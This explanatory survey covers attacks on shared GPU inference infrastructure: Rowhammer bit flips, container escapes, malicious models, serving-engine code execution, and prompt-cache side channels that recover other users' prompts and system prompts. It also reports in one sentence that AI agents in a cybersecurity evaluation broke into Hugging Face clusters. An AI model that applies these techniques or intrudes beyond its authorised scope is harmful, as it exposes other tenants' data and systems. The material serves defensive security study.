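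In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 GPUs and found nearly all their RTX A6000s vulnerable, so the first result was not due to one faulty card. They also edited page tables to reach the host's main memory, which gave an ordinary user's program full control of the machine. A second team independently achieved a similar takeover with an attack called GeForge. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) noted that both attacks work only when it is off, which is the default in firmware settings.

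*GPUBreach* (2026) then took control of the host with the IOMMU enabled. The researchers concluded that kernel drivers trust the GPU too much. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attack also extracted secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library. Control of the host gives an attacker far more than the limited information that contention occasionally leaks.

### What error-correcting memory can stop

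Error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data, was at first a simple defence against bit flips. On NVIDIA's GDDR6 cards, it appears to store one byte of checks for every 16 bytes, which lets it correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error. The "correction" then changes a fourth bit, and the program continues with wrong data.

All eight flips in *GPUHammer* were single-bit flips, so ECC would have corrected them. Lin and colleagues found that turning on ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and reduced usable memory by 6.5%. GDDR6 cards have ECC off by default, and Tom's Hardware notes that some GPUs don't offer it.

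Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, showed that ECC is not enough. Earlier attacks opened the rows beside the target no more often than the decoys, or only slightly more. The new attack concentrates on those rows, at an average of 6.6 openings per interval. Over a full refresh period that is

$$6.6 \times 16{,}384 \approx 108{,}000$$

openings, almost nine times the number that flips the weakest cell. The researchers could do this because the chip's protective refreshes happen only about once every 72 intervals, far less often than earlier work had assumed.

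| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | What the attacker achieved | Worked with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined model accuracy | No |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host, IOMMU off | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host, IOMMU on | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host, IOMMU off | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Crashes and control of the host | Yes |

The counts come from Lin and colleagues; Hu and colleagues report a higher figure for their own attack, around 2,000 flips per GB. GPUThor reached 377,552 flips per GB on the most vulnerable card, an RTX A5000. The highest published figure for ordinary DDR4 computer memory is about 550,000.

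With so many flips, some fall too close together for ECC to correct. The researchers attacked four banks of an A6000 with ECC enabled and caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it missed. On this type of card, a single uncorrectable error stops every tenant's program and forces a reset. The attack caused about one such error an hour, and the researchers estimate that a cloud machine under attack would be unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day. Newer server GPUs can confine the damage to the affected program.

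ECC also failed to prevent a takeover. After detecting an uncorrectable error, the GPU let programs run for about another 10 milliseconds, long enough for an attacker to use a corrupted page table and take over the host if the IOMMU was off. The undetected triple flip allowed a takeover even with the IOMMU on. However, finding suitable cells took four days, and the test assumed that the attacker had the GPU to themselves. Without ECC, the whole attack took about a minute. ECC is still worth having because it makes the attack much slower and produces errors that an administrator can notice.

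NVIDIA changed its advice in August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, told its members that the new guidance is to turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review which users share GPUs. A driver update alone does not fix the problem. Lin and colleagues also found that the counter of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand, which weakens monitoring.

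Isolating tenants' memory is a more direct defence against tampering with their data. Lin and colleagues note in *GPUHammer* that their attack on a neighbour's weights needs both tenants' data in the same memory bank. MIG prevents tenants from sharing a bank, as does giving each customer a whole GPU. None of these studies ran a dedicated Rowhammer test on either defence, and a customer with a whole GPU might still try to attack the host.

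The type of memory also matters. So far, attacks on complete GPUs have succeeded only with GDDR6. GPUThor produced no flips on several other cards, including the L4, L40, RTX 4090 and A30, although the researchers tried only 1 GB of memory on each. The A30 and A100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which NVIDIA reserves for server GPUs. In tests of HBM2 chips on special equipment, cited in *GPUHammer*, bits began to flip after around 20,000 row openings.

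### Laboratory machines and commercial clouds

Four of these six studies (*MoEcho*, *Detokenization Leaks*, *GPUHammer* and *GDDRHammer*) obtained their successful attacks on the researchers' own machines, while *NVBleed* and *GPUThor* succeeded on both local and rented hardware.

GPUThor gives the clearest evidence about clouds. Three of its four vulnerable cards, the A4000, A4500 and A5000, were rented from a provider that had left ECC off and gave customers no way to turn it on. The researchers stayed inside their own virtual machines and used their own A6000 for all tests with ECC enabled. They showed that a commercial cloud rents out vulnerable cards, but they did not reach another customer's data. To do that, an attacker would have to share a card with the victim or escape from their own virtual machine to the host.

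## Broken boundaries in containers and serving software

Flaws in ordinary software can let an attacker get from one tenant's part of a machine to another's, just as flipping bits in memory can. Companies that run customers' own code use containers or virtual machines to keep it apart, while those that only offer access to a model rely mainly on the serving engine to separate tenants' requests.

### What separates programs on a GPU server

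A container holds a program and the files it needs. The operating system gives each container its own view of files, running processes and the network, but all containers on a machine share that operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor gives it a share of the hardware. An attacker who takes over the operating system inside a virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor to reach other tenants.

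GPU containers share more with the host than ordinary containers do. The GPU driver runs in the host's operating system and takes commands from every container that uses the GPU. Each container also needs libraries that match the driver. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes the host's GPU devices, libraries and tools available inside a container as it starts. Wiz, a cloud security company, points out that the toolkit does this from the host, before the container's restrictions are all in force. The toolkit therefore uses the host's privileges to handle files that an attacker may have written.

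The parts of an inference service pass work to each other through internal message queues. Developers often leave these queues without encryption or a login because they assume only trusted programs can reach them.

### Escapes from GPU containers

Wiz found two flaws in the toolkit that let a container take control of its host. To exploit either, an attacker must supply the container's image, the package of files from which it starts. Customers who rent GPUs or upload their own models can often do this.

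The first flaw, CVE-2024-0132, was a race condition. The toolkit checked a location in the container's files and used it a moment later, without checking that it still led to the same place. A malicious container could change where it led in between and gain access to all of the host's files. The access was read-only, but Wiz extended it to full control of the host.

Wiz found the flaw at several cloud providers. At some of them, an attacker could have taken over an entire cluster (a group of machines managed together) that many tenants shared. SC Media's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit bug has widespread impact* reported that more than 35% of cloud environments were at risk. The flaw also affected gVisor, a Google system that adds another layer between containers and the host.

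NVIDIA released a first patch, version 1.16.2, in September 2024, but its security team later found that the fix was incomplete. Wiz held back the technical details until version 1.17.4 completed it.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which was easier to exploit. As a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with full privileges. The helper accepted settings from the container's image, including one that could make it load the attacker's code. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 and affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7. The first flaw did not affect the Container Device Interface, a newer method of attaching GPUs to containers, but the second did in toolkit versions before 1.17.5. NVIDIA fixed the second flaw in version 1.17.8 by keeping such settings away from the helper.

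A year after the fix, the attack still worked on some commercial clouds. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) report that they escaped from their test container at multiple providers and gained full control of the virtual machine around it. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine. If the providers had separated tenants with containers alone, the same escape would have given them control of the physical host and every tenant on it.

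### Uploaded models that reach other customers

Running a stranger's model can mean running their code. Many models come with their own program, and some model files can run code when loaded. Python's pickle format, for example, stores instructions for rebuilding an object along with its data, and Python follows those instructions. In research published in 2024, Wiz used malicious models to break into two hosting platforms, Hugging Face and Replicate.

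Hugging Face scanned uploaded pickle files and marked the dangerous ones, but still ran them because many of its users depended on the format. Researchers at Wiz uploaded a model that ran their code when it received an inference request. They used this access to obtain the credentials of the machine hosting the model, which let them read secrets belonging to other parts of the cluster. In a separate Hugging Face service for hosting applications, they could overwrite other customers' container images in a shared store. Wiz recommended blocking containers' access to the machine's credentials and requiring a login even for internal stores.

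At Replicate, each customer's model ran in a container beside a trusted program called the director, which fetched requests from a queue and returned the results. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* explains that this queue held the prompts and results of many customers. The model and the director ran as separate processes but shared a network connection. The director's messages to the queue were unencrypted, and the model's container had enough network privileges to read them and insert messages of its own. When Wiz tried the attack on a second account of its own, it received that account's prompt and output and showed that it could change the output.

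*Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, recounts that Replicate's engineers knew this traffic needed encryption but thought the containers' network isolation gave them time to add it. They had missed that the model and the director shared a network. On February 2, 2024, just over two weeks after Wiz's first report, Replicate removed the network privileges from all model containers, which was enough to block the attack. It added the encryption by February 20. The company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

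The Replicate test is stronger evidence than the Hugging Face one because data passed between accounts. At Hugging Face, Wiz inferred from the secrets it obtained that it could reach other customers' models. TechTarget reports that Wiz later published similar findings about a third platform, SAP AI Core. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes a related risk on Google's Vertex AI, where a poisoned model that a customer downloaded and deployed could steal that customer's other models.

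In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation carried out a real intrusion into Hugging Face through the service that processes uploaded datasets. According to Nanos and colleagues' timeline, the agents had administrator rights on several clusters 13 hours after they first ran code on individual worker machines. Hugging Face had no rule there to reject containers configured to run with special privileges.

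Safer file formats remove part of the risk. A Safetensors file holds only the model's numbers and a description of them, so loading it does not run code. The format does not protect against a customer who also supplies a program, as at Replicate, or against a model altered to pass data between requests in a batch.

### Flaws in the serving engine

An engine that runs only trusted models can still be attacked through the messages it accepts. The most serious result is remote code execution, in which an outsider runs code of their choice on the server.

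NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server uses a region of shared memory to pass data between two of its own processes. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* showed that an error message could reveal the region's secret name. Triton also lets customers exchange data with it through shared memory, but it did not check whether the region they named was their own. Together, these faults let anyone who could reach the server read and change its internal memory without logging in. Wiz described ways to turn this into full control but did not publish the details. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07 and published the patch in August 2025, 81 days after Wiz reported them.

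Other engines shared one flaw because their developers had copied each other's code. Large engines run as several processes, often on different machines, and many connect them with a messaging library called ZeroMQ. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and unpacks it with pickle, which can execute code hidden in the message. If the engine does not check who sent the message, anyone who can reach the connection can run code on the server.

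Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traced this pattern through six projects. SGLang's vulnerable file began with the note "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's server borrowed from both. When The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* covered the findings in November 2025, two projects still lacked a complete fix.

| Project | Response, according to Oligo Security |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data (October 2024) |
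| vLLM | Made a new version of its engine, without the flaw, the default (May 2025) |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a cryptographic check on messages (May 2025) |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format (June 2025) |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | No fix |

Oligo Security also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. Many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so this count does not measure how many vulnerable engines outsiders could reach. Operators can keep outsiders away by putting these connections on a private network, but that does not stop a tenant whose code already runs inside the network, as Wiz's did at Replicate.

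SGLang had more flaws of this kind in 2026. In March, CERT/CC described three in which SGLang unpacked untrusted pickle data, and version 0.5.10 fixed them. Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* reported three others, with no official patch and no reply from the maintainers.

On July 30, CERT/CC published six more flaws in SGLang. Three allowed remote code execution, and the others could expose internal files, access keys or the model's weights. Most required no login. In one case, SGLang filtered incoming pickle data, but its list of forbidden contents was incomplete. Some of the flaws depended on an optional feature or on how the operator had set up access keys. No patch was available, and CERT/CC had failed to coordinate with the maintainers. It told operators to keep SGLang's interfaces off untrusted networks, disable unused functions and switch off pickle messaging, which was on by default.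 The maintainers had begun replacing pickle with msgpack.

Replacing pickle does not remove every route to code execution. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) lists an SGLang flaw in which the engine evaluated an attacker's input as Python code. It affected versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22, so operators who had upgraded to fix the March flaws were vulnerable to this one.

LMCache, a program that lets several engine processes share a KV cache, also combines pickle with ZeroMQ. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported a severity score of 9.8 and no fix as of October 7. By default, the cache server accepts connections only from its own machine, but LMCache's example setup for clusters opens it to other machines. A GitHub user separately alleged that outsiders can read different tenants' cached data without a login, but the maintainers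 had not confirmed this. Before vLLM 0.30.0, a single request in this setup could also crash the engine for everyone if its salt, which should protect tenants from each other, was malformed.

Remote code execution in an engine defeats the finer protections between tenants. The engine has to hold prompts, answers and the KV cache in readable form, so code running inside it can read them all. Salts and ownership checks no longer help, because the engine applies them and the attacker can now change the engine. An enclave around the engine does not help either. NEAR AI acknowledges in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder who exploited SGLang could have observed confidential requests. The attacker can also alter answers, and Nanos and colleagues warn that a software agent may carry out commands it finds in an answer, which would extend the break-in to the customer's own computers.

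### A test of 25 cloud providers

Nanos and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, tested 32 clusters from 25 "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Between April and July 2026, they looked for configuration errors and flaws that were already public, some for more than three years. They were able to see information about other tenants, break out of containers and virtual machines, and read other tenants' data. The exposed systems included inference services that sell access to models through the OpenRouter marketplace.

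In the most serious case, a cloud provider let its tenants share the software that manages the cluster, against the advice of the software's developers. Many components were more than two years out of date, the network did not block traffic between tenants by default, and the management program on each machine was reachable from the internet. The researchers found three possible ways to attack another tenant. They built one in an afternoon and used it to run code on a second tenant account of their own. A prominent inference provider was renting machines in the same cluster, so its users' prompts were at risk. The cloud provider fixed the problems over the next few months, mostly by upgrading the software and following its documentation.

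Another provider gave each tenant a separate monitoring dashboard, but the access key behind the researchers' dashboard could read every tenant's logs and metrics. The tenants included banks and a national intelligence agency. The data covered GPU use and, for tenants running vLLM, the number of requests and the time to first token. At a third provider, a misconfigured network between GPU servers revealed 532 machine names and endpoints, some of which identified other customers.

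The researchers also examined NVIDIA's BlueField network cards, which contain a small computer. Providers often use these cards to keep tenants' networks separate. In the card's default mode, the host's administrator can access it, and in a GPU cloud that administrator is often the tenant. The researchers found at least one host where this access was open. Reinstalling the host's software does not erase the card, so one customer's tampering could affect the next customer on the same machine.

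The providers fixed the problems or confirmed in writing that they had. Nanos and colleagues do not say how many providers had each fault, so their results show that these failures occur in commercial clouds but not how common they are.

### Shared containers or one virtual machine per tenant

Wiz and SemiAnalysis both advise against using containers as the only barrier between tenants. Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. Nanos and colleagues consider virtual machines on shared hardware safer than containers but still risky.

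Containers add little overhead because tenants share one operating system and one driver. They start quickly, and many small tenants can use the same GPU. But all tenants depend on the same host software, which the operator has to patch quickly. Most of the neoclouds in the SemiAnalysis test updated their software on a fixed cycle of a month or longer.

The overhead of switching to virtual machines depends on what the tenants shared. If each customer runs a different model, they could not have shared weights or batches anyway, so the overhead is mainly memory for more operating systems, slower starts, and GPUs that sit idle when their tenant has no work.

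The cost is much higher when all the tenants use the same model. The 13-billion-parameter model described earlier has 26 GB of weights. A shared engine can serve thirty tenants from one copy. With a separate virtual machine and engine for each tenant, the service needs

$$30 \times 26 \text{ GB} = 780 \text{ GB}$$

of GPU memory for the weights alone, and it has to read all 780 GB, instead of 26 GB, to produce one token for each tenant. A 40 GB GPU has room for only one copy, so the service needs thirty GPUs instead of one. Splitting GPUs into partitions does not avoid this, because each partition needs its own copy. The loss is smaller for a tenant with enough traffic to fill its own batches.

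A service with many small customers can instead run the whole engine inside one virtual machine. This makes it harder for an intruder to reach the rest of the company's systems, but it does not separate the tenants inside the engine from one another. Customers with enough work can pay for their own machines. According to Nanos and colleagues, the leading AI companies rent whole physical clusters and generally give the cloud provider at most read-only access.

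## Learning other users' prompts from the shared prompt cache

A shared prefix cache lets an attacker learn what other tenants have sent by checking guesses at their prompts, without breaking into the serving engine. A cache hit means someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening. It does not identify the sender, although the text itself may, for example by containing a name.

### Guessing a prompt piece by piece

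vLLM chains the keys of its 16-token cache blocks, so a hit on any block confirms all the text through the end of that block. An attacker can therefore guess a prompt one block at a time, keeping each guess that produces a hit.

Suppose, to keep the example short, that a block holds four words and that a clinic's staff send prompts like this one:

| Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Write to patient Anna | Berg about her lymphoma | and book a scan |

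The attacker knows the template but not the first name, surname, illness or test. If there are 1,000 plausible first names, 1,000 surnames, 100 illnesses and 10 tests, guessing the whole prompt at once could take

$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 100 \times 10 = 1{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

attempts. Guessing block by block takes at most 1,000 attempts for the first block, 1,000 × 100 for the second and 10 for the third:

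$$1{,}000 + 100{,}000 + 10 = 101{,}010$$

The second block takes many guesses because the attacker has to get the surname and the illness right at the same time. SGLang stores its cache as a tree that can match single tokens. If each word is one token, the attacker can guess the surname and the illness separately, and the total falls to 2,110. Large blocks are a bigger obstacle when the attacker knows no template and has to guess all 16 tokens of a block at once.

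The attacker's own guesses also enter the cache, so sending the same guess a second time may produce a hit even if the guess was wrong.

### Attacks on laboratory servers

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, detected hits from the time to first token. One extra cached token saves very little time. Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per model parameter, so for a model of 7 billion parameters on an NVIDIA A100 GPU they estimated

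$$\frac{2 \times 7 \times 10^9}{312 \times 10^{12} \text{ per second}} \approx 0.045 \text{ ms}$$

Loading the token's stored keys and values takes less than a hundredth of that. Ordinary variation in GPU speed can hide such a small difference, so the researchers timed each guess alongside a prompt ending in a rare token, which would almost certainly miss. A single comparison detected 88% of hits and wrongly flagged 10% of misses. With ten comparisons per guess, the figures improved to 99% and 0.3%. The researchers sent 15 unrelated requests to push their own guesses out of the cache, which took about five seconds.

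The attack targeted a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer places before every user's message. This made the attack easier because the attacker could put the prompt back in the cache at any time by sending the chatbot an ordinary message. The attacker guessed each next token using a language model trained on similar system prompts. Recovering a token took 5.57 guesses on average, and each guess took about 20 queries.

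Song and colleagues report a success rate of 89%, which is not the share of text they recovered. They stopped attacking a prompt after 80 failed guesses at one position. In the more successful half of the 200 prompts, the attack recovered 11.58 tokens on average, and its longest recovery was 81 tokens. The server was on a local network. The researchers did not try to evict entries from a public service's cache because this could have disturbed other users.

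In February 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented *I Know What You Asked*, which describes PromptPeek, an attack that avoids precise timing. It uses a scheduling rule called longest prefix match, under which SGLang first serves the waiting request with the most text in the cache. The attacker sends a group of identical dummy requests, then several candidates, then more dummies. Each dummy ends in an unlikely symbol, as in "Imagine you are %".

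By the time the engine sorts its queue, it has processed the first dummies, so the dummies still waiting match the cache on all four tokens. If the victim's prompt began "Imagine you are an", the candidate with "an" also matches on four tokens and keeps its place between the two groups of dummies. A candidate with "a" matches on only three and moves to the end of the queue. The attacker can recognise a correct guess because its reply arrives before the last dummies' replies.

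The researchers tested PromptPeek on Llama 2 13B, running on one A100. Background knowledge reduced the number of requests needed to recover the first token of "Frankish" from 4,093 to 24. An attacker who knew the template of a fitness prompt could recover the user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests.

These counts leave out the dummy requests. Each group of dummies has to be larger than the engine's maximum batch size of 16, so a round that tests one candidate needs at least 34 of them. At that rate, the fitness example would take about 2,100 requests in total. The victim's prompt also has to stay in the cache throughout the attack. When the researchers simulated more than about 200 users, each sending 40 requests every three hours, the attack recovered much shorter stretches of text.

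Wu and colleagues describe longest prefix match as SGLang's default. Sun and Xiao found that the newer version 0.5.16 admits requests in order of arrival by default, so PromptPeek would now work only where the operator has chosen longest prefix match. Attacks based on the time to first token do not depend on that setting.

Other researchers have tried to produce better guesses. *InputSnatch* (2024), by Zheng and colleagues, combines timing with a generator trained to propose candidates. Song and colleagues, who developed a competing attack, say InputSnatch can recover whole 16-token blocks from vLLM, but only if the attacker knows the fixed text around the private part. *OptiLeak* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, produces guesses using reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward.

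Song and colleagues also attacked semantic caches, which store finished answers and return them to anyone who asks a similar enough question. A cached answer arrives in milliseconds, while a new one can take seconds, so an attacker can easily detect a cache hit. However, a hit shows only that someone asked something similar. In one test with GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, the attacker tried to learn whether someone had asked about a particular person with a particular illness. The attacker detected 81.4% of such requests with one probe and 95.4% with five differently worded probes.

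The five probes also wrongly flagged 15.2% of requests about the same person with a different illness. The average false-positive rate was lower, at 5.6%, because half of the comparison requests were unrelated to the subject and almost never triggered a false alarm. For someone trying to learn a named person's diagnosis, the 15.2% rate matters most.

### Attacks on prompts with retrieved documents

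Many services look up documents relevant to a question and insert them into the prompt, often after text specific to the user. Prefix caching cannot reuse a document when the text before it differs. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with a 300-token document. A correct guess at the document saved 17.68 milliseconds when the attacker also knew the text before it, but only 0.06 milliseconds otherwise.

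LMCache can reuse a document's keys and values wherever the document appears. It loads complete chunks of 256 tokens from the cache, and the engine recomputes what is left over. For a document of $L$ tokens, the measured delay in milliseconds was roughly

$$T(L) \approx T_0 + 38.6 \left\lfloor \frac{L}{256} \right\rfloor + 0.13\,(L \bmod 256)$$

where $T_0$ is a fixed delay. The researchers' attack, SpliceLeak, uses this pattern to estimate the length of the private text in front of a shared document. It then guesses that text backwards, starting with the token next to the document. A correct token reduces the amount of recomputation, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner. As in PromptPeek, a language model proposes the candidates.

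The attacker has to know or guess the document and share a cache with the victim. The paper reports success rates of up to 100% on vLLM with LMCache when there were few possible answers. It gives the precision of its length estimate as a single token in one place and as 30 tokens either way in another. In a separate test with 16,000-token prompts, cache hits saved 464 milliseconds out of about 8,120, but this came from only 30 measurements. The p-value was 0.025, meaning random variation alone would produce a difference this large about once in 40 tests.

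| Attack | Sign of a hit | What the attacker knows beforehand | Requests per recovered token | Text recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Bird | Time to first token | Many similar system prompts | 111 | 11.6 tokens on average in the better half of prompts |
| PromptPeek | Order of replies | Nothing about the prompt | 126 to 212, plus dummies | 81% |
| PromptPeek | Order of replies | The template | 50 to 132, plus dummies | 99% of the user's entries |
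| PromptPeek | Order of replies | The user's entries and the answer | 18 to 59, plus dummies | 91% of the template |
| SpliceLeak | Time to first token | The retrieved document | 63 at best | Up to 100% with few possible answers |

All these attacks also assume that the attacker knows how the model splits text into tokens, which model makers usually publish.

### An audit of commercial services

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 providers shared caches between users. They ran the tests in September and October 2024, using their own accounts for both victim and attacker.

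The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each one token. The attacker then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters but a different ending. For comparison, the researchers also timed completely new random prompts. Two random prompts have less than one chance in $10^{25}$ of sharing even their first 15 letters, so accidental cache hits were not a concern.

They collected 250 times of each kind and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions:

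$$D = \max_t \left[ F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t) \right]$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of requests whose first token arrived within time $t$. Without caching, the two curves should differ only by chance. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 million tests. They first tested one user in both roles, then two users in the same organization, then two unrelated users.

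Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared the cache between unrelated users: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At Azure and OpenAI, the researchers found this sharing only for an embedding model, which turns text into a vector for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organization, as both companies' documentation stated.

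For most of the affected services, one request from the victim was enough to reveal that the cache was shared. The embedding models took 25 requests, possibly because each server had its own cache and requests went to servers at random. On such a service, an attacker could more easily detect a prompt that an application sends repeatedly than a message someone sends once.

A timing test can miss a cache that exists. Gu and colleagues found no difference in DeepSeek's response times, even though DeepSeek's usage reports confirmed cache hits. Song and colleagues did find a difference using documents of 12,000 tokens or more, so text length may explain why the results differed.

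Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, including ending cache sharing between organizations and correcting documentation. OpenAI fixed the cache sharing in its embedding model.

The audit showed that an attacker could check whether a known text was cached, but it did not show that an attacker could recover an unknown prompt. Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts token by token and could not reliably detect whether one more token was cached. They also could not just repeat the measurement, because each attempt added their own guess to the cache.

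### Where providers now separate customers

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, collected the providers' documented cache boundaries in August 2026:

| Service | Who can reuse the same cache entries |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Members of one organization |
| Anthropic's own API | Users of one workspace, a subdivision of an organization |
| Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | Members of one organization |
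| Google Gemini | Users of one project |

In vLLM, the operator controls which requests can share cache entries by giving them the same salt. Sun and Xiao note that vLLM and Fireworks cite timing attacks as a reason for their isolation features.

These account-level boundaries do not separate the users of an application that sends all their requests through one account. Song and colleagues built such an application, a document summariser, on DeepSeek's service. To find out which of 200 known documents another user had uploaded, one user submitted each document and counted a reply within two seconds as a hit. The test averaged 89% accuracy, with a 5% false-positive rate.

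### Resellers that merge their customers

The same problem affects resellers on a larger scale. OpenRouter, for example, gives its customers access to models from many providers. Each customer has a separate OpenRouter key, but OpenRouter normally forwards their requests under its own account with the provider. The provider therefore treats them all as one customer and lets their requests share a cache.

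In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested for cache sharing between accounts in November and December 2025, using models hosted by OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. Fahey found no sharing when requests went directly to the providers, but found it at all three when requests went through OpenRouter. At Groq, every reply that reported a number of cached tokens showed a hit on the other account's text. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests produced such a hit, but the prompts were random, so even a few hits showed that the accounts were not separate. The sharing disappeared when each OpenRouter customer supplied their own provider key.

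An attacker often does not need to measure time at all. Providers charge less for cached input, so many state in each reply how many tokens came from the cache. In 380 responses that Sun and colleagues examined for *KeyPooling*, response time was barely better than chance at identifying hits. They used the reported counts instead, in a test of four requests:

1. Alice sends a new, long prompt.
2. Bob, another customer of the same reseller, sends the same prompt.
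3. Alice sends it again.
4. Bob sends an unrelated prompt.

If the customers share a cache, the second and third requests show cached tokens and the others show none. If each has a separate cache, only the third does. The third request also confirms that the provider cached the prompt. Without it, zero cached tokens for Bob could mean that caching had failed.

The researchers ran this test on NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API, five open-source gateways that companies can use to build services like OpenRouter. None assigned customers to separate provider keys by default. When two customers shared a key, Bob's request hit Alice's cached text through all five gateways, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI reported 1,408 cached tokens each time.

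Buying more provider keys separates customers' caches only if the operator ties each customer to one key and prevents the gateway from switching to another when a request fails. Three of the gateways choose a key anew for each request, so one customer's prompts gradually enter every key's cache. The keys must also belong to separate cache areas, because two OpenAI keys from the same organization share a cache.

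Large resellers may not be able to get a separate cache for each customer. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organization, and OpenAI creates additional organizations only on request. If a reseller divides 1,000 customers evenly among 100 workspaces, each customer still shares a cache with nine others. A leak can also be worse in a small group, because a cache hit leaves fewer possible senders.

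Sun and colleagues also tested OpenRouter, choosing 28 popular models before seeing any results. Twelve showed cache sharing between accounts on at least one route, and one showed none on the route tested. Results for eleven were inconclusive, and the researchers did not test the other four. The twelve models accounted for 33.7% of the token volume of all 28 and 7.1% of OpenRouter's total volume. These percentages measure the models' popularity, not how much customer traffic was exposed, because a model may have several routes and the researchers used only one pair of accounts.

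A separate comparison on one OpenRouter route supports Fahey's explanation. Bob's request got a cache hit on Alice's text in all five trials when requests went through OpenRouter's own account, and in none of five when each customer supplied their own provider key. If the provider had shared its cache across all accounts, the separate keys would have made no difference.

### Reading unknown text through a reseller

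Attackers can start with a long stretch of known text, because software agents place public instructions before the user's request. Sun and colleagues examined 17 published versions of the prompts that the coding tools Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode send. Each began with 1,559 to 8,794 tokens that stay the same every time. This exceeds the minimum length that providers commonly set for caching, which was 256 or 1,024 tokens in the services studied.

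The researchers then tried to recover what followed a known opening, using a Grok model on a commercial reseller. The secret was a sequence of eight words, each from a list of four, which gives

$$4^8 = 65{,}536$$

possible sequences. To separate the victim's text from their own guesses, they kept a second, "shadow" prompt that received the same guesses but had no victim. For the first word, the three wrong guesses scored 15 cached tokens below the shadow, and the right one scored 14 below. This difference of one token reappeared at every position, and the researchers recovered all eight words. When they repeated the procedure without the victim's text, all four candidates scored the same, so their own earlier guesses could not explain the result.

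With $n$ positions and $\alpha$ candidates for each, the attack takes

$$n(3\alpha + 4)$$

requests, or 128 in this test. For eight words from a list of 2,048, it would take 49,184. An attacker who accepted more errors could use fewer, but the cached text would still have to survive until the end.

The test was also unusually favourable. Two other runs, with eight candidates per position, stopped when one request failed to reach the cached text. The reported counts were also often too coarse. Only one of eleven Grok versions at one reseller gave counts that consistently distinguished single tokens, and two gave them in blocks of 128. Sun and colleagues found no stable way to recover arbitrary text from a commercial service. Their evidence is much stronger for checking whether someone has sent a known text, such as a leaked system prompt or a particular document.

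### Keeping a reseller's customers apart

The clearest remedy is to give each customer a separate cache area that the provider enforces, for example by letting customers supply their own provider keys. Customers then lose some of the convenience and pricing that attract them to a reseller. A provider could instead accept a salt for each of the reseller's customers, as vLLM does, but no provider in the *KeyPooling* study offered a salt with a security guarantee.

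OpenAI accepts a cache key with each request. When the researchers had NewAPI derive this key from the customer's identity, sharing between customers stopped in all three trials, while each customer could still reuse their own cached text. But OpenAI describes the key as a way to influence routing and hit rates, and Fahey points out that requests with different keys can still reach the same server, so the key doesn't guarantee isolation.

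The reseller also has to calculate the value itself, because an attacker who can choose it can copy another customer's. The value must stay attached to the request through every retry and every gateway. In a test with two gateways in a row, the second replaced the customer identity from the first, and customers shared the cache again.

Giving every customer a separate cache is expensive when agents send the same public instructions. Sun and colleagues estimated the cost by replaying 5,713 requests from real conversations, each preceded by one of five public agent prompts. Full separation raised the modelled cost to between 2.29 and 3.14 times that of sharing everything. Sharing only the public instructions added 1.7% to 2.5%.

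This is safe only if the operator keeps all private text out of the shared part, including memories, retrieved documents and details that the software inserts automatically. The shared part must also end where one of the provider's reporting blocks ends, or the last shared block would contain the beginning of someone's private text. Some defences share private text too and try to hide cache hits, but Sun and Xiao could still detect a hit from the timing of the requests queued behind it.

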